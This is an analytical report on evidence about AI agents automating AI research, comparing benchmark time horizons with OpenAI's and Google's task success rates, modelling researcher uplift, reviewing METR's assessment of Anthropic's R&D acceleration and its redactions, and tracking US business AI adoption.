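The update also breaks success down by kind of work. The second and fourth figures below come from a Russian news report on it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

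| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

In October, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower on tasks that take 4–8 hours than on tasks that take 2–4 hours. The gap between the best and worst kinds of work in the table is 54 points. Some of that gap may also reflect length, since checking on a training run is probably quicker than writing a serving system. Even so, a manager who wants to know whether an agent can do a task would learn more from the kind of task than from whether it takes three hours or six.

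Google published a similar chart when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covered only one period. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research while people remain involved.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared both companies' figures with what benchmarks would predict. By his reading, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

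He based his benchmark predictions on the capabilities index (ECI), using the rule that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five additional points. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, which implies predictions of about 8.8 and 6.2 hours. He puts the overestimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario at more than 100 times.

These predictions are not METR measurements. The latest 80% horizon Naam cites from METR's chart is about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. An error of five index points would change a prediction by a factor of two, but the gap is too large for such errors to explain. A model with an 80% horizon of 8.8 hours should complete more than 80% of tasks that take 4–8 hours, but OpenAI's agents completed 35%.

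The two sets of figures may measure human time differently. Kwa and colleagues explain that METR's times are for people who know the field but have no context for the particular task. OpenAI describes its figure only as the estimated time a human would take. If that human is a researcher who already knows the code, an outsider would need much longer for the same task. In METR's small comparison, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long. Naam accepts that the two measures could differ by a factor of up to about ten.

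The table shows Naam's benchmark prediction for OpenAI, corrected for this. It uses METR's success curve and assumes that the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, a ratio in the middle of METR's usual range.

| | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with no correction | 91% | 85% |
| Prediction if an outsider needs 5 times as long | 73% | 59% |
| Prediction if an outsider needs 10 times as long | 59% | 45% |
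| Prediction if an outsider needs 18 times as long | 47% | 33% |
| OpenAI's agents in October | 46% | 35% |

A factor of 18 would explain the whole shortfall on these tasks. But 18 is the top of a range from a handful of repairs at one organisation, so it is unlikely to apply to all of OpenAI's research. A factor of 10 would still explain most of the shortfall.

The correction makes the benchmark look less wrong, but it does not make the agents more useful. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so to find out whether AI can replace them, the company has to compare AI with them rather than with an outsider.

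Human help may make the gap look smaller than it is. In OpenAI's September figures, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks, whereas METR's models work alone. Counting those tasks as successes makes the agents look more independent than they are. The November figures cover tasks that agents complete on their own, so they may already exclude tasks where people stepped in.

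### A constant gap or a growing one

If AI's horizon on real work stays 33 times shorter than its horizon on tests, the gap is about five doublings. If horizons double every 131 days, AI reaches any given horizon on real work 22 months after it reaches it on tests. Some forecasters have allowed for such a gap. Lifland's required horizon for an automated coder was about 130 years of human work on METR's scale, which would still be about four years on real work.

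Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. OpenAI's published success rates give a rough check over a slightly longer period. Fitting METR's curve through the two rates for March, and again through the two for October, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
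|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

A horizon that doubled every 131 days would have grown 3.1 times over those seven months. So the horizon on real work grew almost as fast as the horizon on tests at 50% success but, as Naam says, much more slowly at 80%.

The choice between these two rows shifts the forecast by about twelve years. If each horizon keeps growing at its pace in the table, the 50% horizon will reach a working month in the spring of 2029 and the 80% horizon in 2041. If the 80% horizon instead starts growing at the pace of METR's tests, it will reach a working month in early 2030.

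The 2041 date is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If OpenAI's agents had completed 32% of the 4–8 hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. The horizon would then have doubled about every six months since March, instead of every 19 months. A three-point drop in one success rate would therefore remove most of the apparent slowdown, even though it means the agents did worse. Naam used success rates for a range of task lengths, so his estimate should be less sensitive to such changes, but it covers only four months at one company.

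Impossible tasks also distort the 80% horizon. Benchmark designers remove them, but researchers assign them without knowing. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent that succeeds at 80% of the possible ones scores only 72% overall. Reading the October curve at 72% instead of 80% moves the horizon from about 16 minutes to about 32. If one request in five were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon above zero, however capable it became. Naam adjusts for impossible tasks and reports that uncertainty in the adjustment does not change his conclusions much. But the size of any such adjustment is a judgement, and it affects the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

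Researchers also change what they delegate as agents improve. Suppose a team gives its agents 90 routine tasks and 10 open-ended ones in March. The agents complete 60% of the routine tasks and 10% of the open-ended ones, for an overall rate of 55%. By October, they complete 75% of routine tasks and 25% of open-ended ones, so the team now gives them 50 of each. The overall rate falls to 50%, even though the agents have improved at both kinds of task.

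OpenAI's September post found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Researchers may also learn which requests are hopeless and stop making them, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the rise since March may come from changes in what people delegate.

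Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can reliably do at work. His evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The growth appears at 80% success but hardly at all at 50%, and the data cover a few months in which researchers were changing how they used the agents.

### Success half the time

How the agent is used determines which of the two success rates matters. A researcher who can quickly see whether an attempt worked gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time, because she can run it again or do the task herself. A company that wants to replace her with the agent needs it to be far more reliable.

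Marcus and Davis argue that the time horizon, which combines human time with a 50% success rate, is an arbitrary measure because task length is only one of many things that affect whether an AI succeeds. For example, people need longer to count the words in a longer passage, but ordinary software has done it almost perfectly for decades, while early versions of GPT could miscount as few as a dozen words. They add that AI can answer some questions reliably and not others, and that METR's graph doesn't show which.

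A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose task length were all that counted, and an AI were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing would halve with each additional stretch of length *h*, where *h* is its 50% horizon:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t* = 0.32*h*. The 80% horizon would always be about a third of the 50% horizon.

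Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which is about 9% of the 50% horizon. A third of the 50% horizon would be about 96 minutes.

| | Equal risk in every minute | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 |
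|---|---|---|
| Success on a 27-minute task | 94% | 80% |
| Success on a 289-minute task | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 19-hour task | 6% | 31% |
| Horizon at 99% success | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

The bottom two rows extend the curve beyond what METR could measure well, and METR had little data on long tasks for this model. But the pattern is typical, since the ratio METR usually finds is also below a third.

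Opus 4.5 failed at short tasks more often than equal risk would predict, and it would succeed at long ones more often. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for AI, which can do some very long tasks but not some short ones. This supports Marcus and Davis's point that a manager cannot use a horizon to tell which tasks are safe to hand over. The horizon is still useful for tracking progress, because a model with a longer horizon does better on the same set of tasks.

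The figures for Opus 4.5 also bear on Naam's claim about growth. Its 50% horizon was the highest METR had measured, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so progress at 80% seemed to have stalled. Within months, the 80% horizon on METR's chart had reached about 4 hours, with Claude Mythos Preview. METR had changed its set of tasks in between, which may account for some of the jump. Still, because the stall was brief, a few months of slow growth at OpenAI give little reason to expect a long slowdown.

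### Freelance projects

OpenAI's and Google's figures cover only AI research. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. Its 240 projects span 23 fields and took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The average was about 25 hours per project.

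The AI has to complete each project from start to finish. People then compare its work with what the paid professional delivered and judge whether a client would accept it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score was 2.5% when the index was released. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports the newer results.

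| System | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|
| Best agent at release | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in the Claude Cowork app | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, it should have succeeded at about 35% of 25-hour tasks, but it succeeded at 4% of these projects. The comparison is rough, because a few very long projects may raise the average length and much of the work involves images or video. Success also means matching a professional, which is harder than passing an automatic test. But the shortfall is in the same direction as OpenAI's.

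The trend points the opposite way from Naam's argument. The best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, a 7.5-fold increase in the odds of success. On the same curve, that is equivalent to a horizon doubling about every two and a half months, faster than on METR's tests. If the odds rose as much again over the following eight months, the score would be about 59%. However, two points are weak evidence of a trend, and some of the improvement came from the software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety strengthened for the latest tests. The scores do show that AI can be improving very fast on a benchmark where it still fails five times out of six.

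These projects also leave out part of a freelancer's job, since the client has already written the brief and nobody asks for changes halfway through. An AI that scored 100% would show that it could complete commissions, but not that it could find clients or work out what they wanted.

### Research with no answer key

The case for rapid automation depends most on whether AI can do open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance what a good result looks like. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They worked with the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers, who wrote out the main question each paper addressed. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI agents then tried to answer the same questions with thousands of dollars' worth of model use available. Because the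 papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training.

Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The team repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

This task closely matches what a superhuman AI researcher would have to do, so the result is more relevant than a higher score on a coding test. However, the study covers only two papers. The judges had spent months on their own answers and may have been harsh on a different approach, although they also knew the subject better than any outside reviewer could. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. The study is good evidence that AI models were better at engineering than at research judgement in the summer of 2026, but it is weak evidence of how long that will last.

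That November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a similarly split result from METR's harder tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR tested models' judgement by asking them to design new evaluations of AI, which its staff then scored. The staff found none of the designs useful. They design evaluations for a living, so they can recognise a good design, but most human newcomers might also fail to meet their standard. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

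According to Infobae, some of OpenAI's own researchers see the same weakness. They think agents still lack research taste and produce poor work that people have to check closely before building on it. But one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

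## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI may already be speeding up research at AI companies, even though it cannot yet do that research alone. An agent that lacks research taste can still save time for a researcher who has it, because she can choose the experiment and have the agent write the code. Companies and commentators describe this effect with four quantities that are easy to confuse.

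| Quantity | Meaning | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | The fraction of a company's new code that AI produces | Time spent instructing AI and checking its code, and all work other than coding |
| Researcher's uplift | The factor by which AI raises one person's output | Time spent waiting for chips to run experiments |
| Company's research speed | The factor by which the whole company makes discoveries faster | How much harder the next discoveries are to find |
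| Growth in model capability | The rate at which the company's models improve on tests | Whether better test scores mean more useful models |

### How a speed-up shrinks

Consider a researcher who spends half her time coding. A project takes her 100 hours, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. She still needs 50 hours for everything else, plus 5 hours for the code, so she finishes in 55 hours and is 1.8 times as fast as before. In general, if coding takes up a share *c* of her time and becomes *g* times faster:

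$$\text{uplift} = \frac{1}{(1-c) + c/g}$$

| Share of time spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4 |

A company's research speeds up less than its researchers do, because faster researchers still compete for the same chips. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, cites a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Under this rule, if compute stays the same, a company's research speed rises roughly with the 0.55th power of its researchers' speed. Researchers who work 1.8 times as fast would make the company about 1.4 times as fast, and they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double its speed.

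When a company doubles its research speed, its models do not keep improving twice as fast for long. In an invented example, a company's research effort doubles every year, and its models improve by the same amount each time its total effort to date doubles. AI then makes all its research twice as fast, and the speedup stays at that level. The models improve 1.6 times as fast as before in the first year, 1.2 times in the second and 1.1 times in the third. The company ends up about a year ahead of its old schedule and stays there. For its models to keep improving at twice the old pace, AI's contribution, or something else, would have to keep growing.

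### Why forecasters distrust what researchers report

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are the easiest to collect, but a trial that METR ran in early 2025 is the main reason to doubt them. METR randomly chose which tasks a group of open-source developers could use AI for. Kwa reports that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. A task that would have taken ten hours without AI took about twelve with it, and the developers thought it had taken a little over eight.

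Kwa attributes part of this error to inexperience with AI. The developers also had models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so the slowdown is a poor guide to how newer models affect developers' speed. But the developers were wrong about whether AI helped at all, which is a good reason to be careful with anyone's estimate of how much it helps.

METR's progress report for February 2026 described new data on how AI speeds up developers (METR (2026)). According to Kwa, however, METR could no longer conduct a randomised trial because developers wanted AI so much. A trial only of people willing to work without AI would leave out many of those it helps most, and so would probably underestimate the uplift. In a METR survey of a wide range of engineers and researchers, the average self-reported uplift was about 2. The developers' reluctance to give up AI suggests that it helps them,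 but the 2025 trial showed that people can value a tool that slows them down.

Anthropic also relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models when it argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of the models automating research with catastrophic results. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey was little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

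That spring, Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold productivity uplift from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely. Researchers who report a fourfold uplift may be thinking mainly of the tasks they give to AI.

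### What eight times as much code implies

Code output is easier to measure than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its shared software. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody outside Anthropic had audited these figures, which the company published days after filing to go public.

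A share of 80% does not measure how fast the engineers work. If instructing AI and checking its work took as long as typing the code used to, the engineers would get no more done than before. The increase in volume is more informative, but Anthropic itself says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

In July 2026, Kwa calculated what an eightfold increase would imply for research. He used a standard economic model in which a researcher divides her time between coding and other work so as to get as much research done as possible:

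$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

*U* is the researcher's uplift, *M* is the growth in code output, and *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up coding. β, which Kwa sets at half, is the share of time she spent coding before AI. σ measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

If σ is 0, extra code is useless without more of everything else. A researcher who codes ten times faster then gets 1.8 times as much done, as in the simple calculation above, and has no use for more than twice as much code as before. Within the model, an eightfold increase in code rules this case out, so Anthropic's researchers must have changed how they work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of them told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and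 now try far more ideas.

The table shows what else would have to be true for output to rise eightfold.

| How well code makes up for other work (σ) | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well (2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift is nearly the same in every row. If extra code is of little use, researchers spend less time coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if coding became extremely fast. They gain mainly from the hours this frees for other work. If extra code is very useful, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to *U* = *M*<sup>β</sup>, which here is the square root of 8.

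Kwa lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 because AI probably speeds up routine code more than critical code. His central figure of 2.5 includes only the effect on coding. If AI also made all other work 1.3 times faster, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and Kwa gives three reasons why it may not be. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who used AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Researchers may also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching long agent runs and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. The economist Tom Cunningham calls these "Cadillac tasks". Finally,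 people may have AI write code because they enjoy it.

Nate Rush disagreed with Kwa about how much these problems matter. He suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of the remaining code might have very little value. That would reduce the eightfold increase in code to about a 2.5-fold increase in useful code. The next table applies Kwa's simplest formula and Greenblatt's rule to each assumption.

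| Growth in useful code | Researcher's uplift | Company's research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times (every line counts) | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 4.4 times (corrected for wordiness as in the 2025 trial) | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 times (Rush's suggestion) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Kwa replies that wordiness cannot explain the recent growth. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, and the newer models were not noticeably wordier. This reply deals well with wordiness but not with low-value code, since a better agent makes it easier to produce things nobody needs. Rush also doubts that any single measure can show what is happening this early.

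In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Every row of the table is consistent with that statement, though the higher rows are hard to distinguish from a doubling. Anthropic has not published how it reached its conclusion and, as Naam notes, has not released task data as detailed as OpenAI's.

In September, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings made with Anthropic's own models. If people no longer had to spend any time on that 26%, they could do about 1.35 times as much of everything else (1/0.74). The true gain could be smaller because supervision takes time, or larger because AI also helps with work it does not lead.

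### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether Anthropic's models are improving faster, which none of the figures above directly measures. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

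Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) includes METR's list of the data it received. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and documents on research AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 employees and met often with two researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. Brinsa reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

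METR estimated that the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also weighing other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

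Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* gives in German, a marked acceleration would be surprising because improvements get harder to find and progress depends partly on ever larger training runs. Other inputs would therefore have to grow remarkably fast to raise the overall pace.

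### How firm the doubling is

According to Brinsa, the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects possible errors in each model's score but not uncertainty about the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
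|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, perhaps as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 |

The choice of models matters because a single large jump can look like a faster trend. Zvi acknowledges that, from public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then grew at its old rate. According to The Indian Express, METR's data included three newer internal models, which finished training between July and October 2026. These made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump, but they cover only a few months, and nobody outside Anthropic can test them.

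The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, making its later growth look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. If the first reason is right, much of the apparent doubling comes from comparing later growth with a starting period that looked slower than it was.

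METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would affect every comparison with that period. If a fair baseline were 20% faster than the one METR measured, the 1.9 figure would fall to 1.6, and if it were 50% faster, to about 1.3.

Benjamin Todd raised a similar question about revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published months before METR's study. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it 81 times in a year. Todd asked whether Anthropic would stay close to its longer-term growth of about tenfold a year once it could no longer take market share from OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's rate. A company that is catching up can grow very quickly even if the industry is not accelerating. The same could be true of capability, since a company that is behind can adopt methods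 others have already proved. Catching up explains a temporary burst better than it explains growth that continues after the company reaches the front of the field.

The index also favours easily checked tasks, so it could rise quickly without much improvement in the models' judgement. Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the index's benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

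METR also lists reasons for a higher estimate: some growth rates seemed to have increased again recently, automation could speed up progress further, and the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's practical impact. Overall, Anthropic's models were probably improving faster in 2026 than before, but the evidence does not establish whether the speedup was closer to a factor of 1.4 or 2.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

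METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with substantial uncertainty. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2. Progress is then about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2) as it would have been without AI. The table shows how this factor changes if the 80% share or the doubling is wrong.

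| Total acceleration | Factor due to AI if AI caused 80% of the increase | Factor due to AI if AI caused 50% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The November 2026 forecasts used the middle row's factor of 1.7. The range of assumptions METR considers plausible, including that AI caused only a little over half of the acceleration, would support almost any factor from about 1.2 to 2.1.

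METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more compute every year before October 2025, so compute could explain faster progress only if it had started growing faster.

Other inputs are harder to rule out. Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much came from AI. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a wave of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. This argument is stronger against a single breakthrough than against hiring, because a company with fast-growing revenue can keep adding staff and buying chips for experiments.

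AI progress can accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves against four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which are trained with a new method to work through a problem at length before answering. That finding does not explain Anthropic's speed-up after October 2025, but it means that a steeper curve alone is not evidence that AI is improving itself.

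METR also uses interviews and polls to argue that AI is the main cause. In informal Slack polls, the company's employees used emoji to report how much faster AI made them. In October, they reported an average speedup of about 12 times with the most capable internal model, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and because individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4, but dividing 12 by 1.4 still leaves more than 8. By Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 8 would make the company more than three times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. A research speed-up of 1.7 would need an uplift of only 2.6 by the same rule. Either staff exaggerated much more than the developers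 did, or they were describing only the tasks they used AI for.

The interviews are more useful for showing how AI helps. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It could not yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" that this might soon change. Kwa's calculation shows that an AI that only assists people can still speed up research substantially. However, that speed-up is limited as long as people have to do part of the work, and autonomous AI could remove the limit.

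METR sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further, because it observed neither major bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns. It cautions that it may have missed important bottlenecks.

### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted, from METR's report of about 100 pages, most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on them. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

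Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and working on safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged it could lose future access to companies if it criticised the redactions.

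Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, which argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable motive for hiding research methods but a weaker one for hiding estimates of how much AI contributes, although such estimates could be hard to explain without the methods. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

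### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The size of the factor also matters for Anthropic's safety commitments. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

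In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had also become less confident in this assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

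METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the threshold.

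In the filings for its share sale, Anthropic then said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's study as evidence that Anthropic had already met it. That reading also depends on the baseline. The policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, whereas METR's is the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow. METR's estimate of about 2 would put Anthropic at the threshold only if Anthropic had not sustained a faster rate earlier.

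On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no AI can develop its successor yet, but that one may be able to before long, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches. He announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify either measure, and that Anthropic alone decides which work is exempt as safety research.

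Both measures will complicate the next estimate of Anthropic's pace, because a slower rise in its index could reflect a deliberate delay rather than a weaker contribution from AI. The 14-day rule could also provide better evidence than surveys do. Anthropic could compare how much its capability researchers achieve just before and just after they gain access to a new model. The researchers would still have the previous model during the wait, so this rough comparison would measure only the latest improvement, not AI's whole contribution.

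## Whether capability is reaching firms, output and jobs

AI could greatly speed up research at Anthropic without showing up in national statistics, because one company is a tiny part of the economy. For AI to change the economy, many firms have to use it, produce more because of it, and change how many people they employ as a result. In 2026, use grew quickly, output grew much less, and few firms reported any effect on jobs.

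### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys a rotating sample of 1.2 million businesses. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), each business gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks, and about 20,000 answer in a typical two-week round. The Bureau has reworded its AI question twice. The first two figures below come from *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), and the rest come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

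| Date | What the question covered | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | About 10% |
| 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| 5 April 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

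The jump in November 2025 came mostly from a change in the question's wording. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could answer "no" to the old question and "yes" to the new one, so a chart that joins the two series exaggerates the increase.

In October 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its survey to comply with an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms answering "do not know" when asked whether they use AI then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering "yes" slipped from 24.6% to 24.2% (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose slightly, from 27% to 28%, so the dip in "yes" answers is poor evidence of a slowdown.

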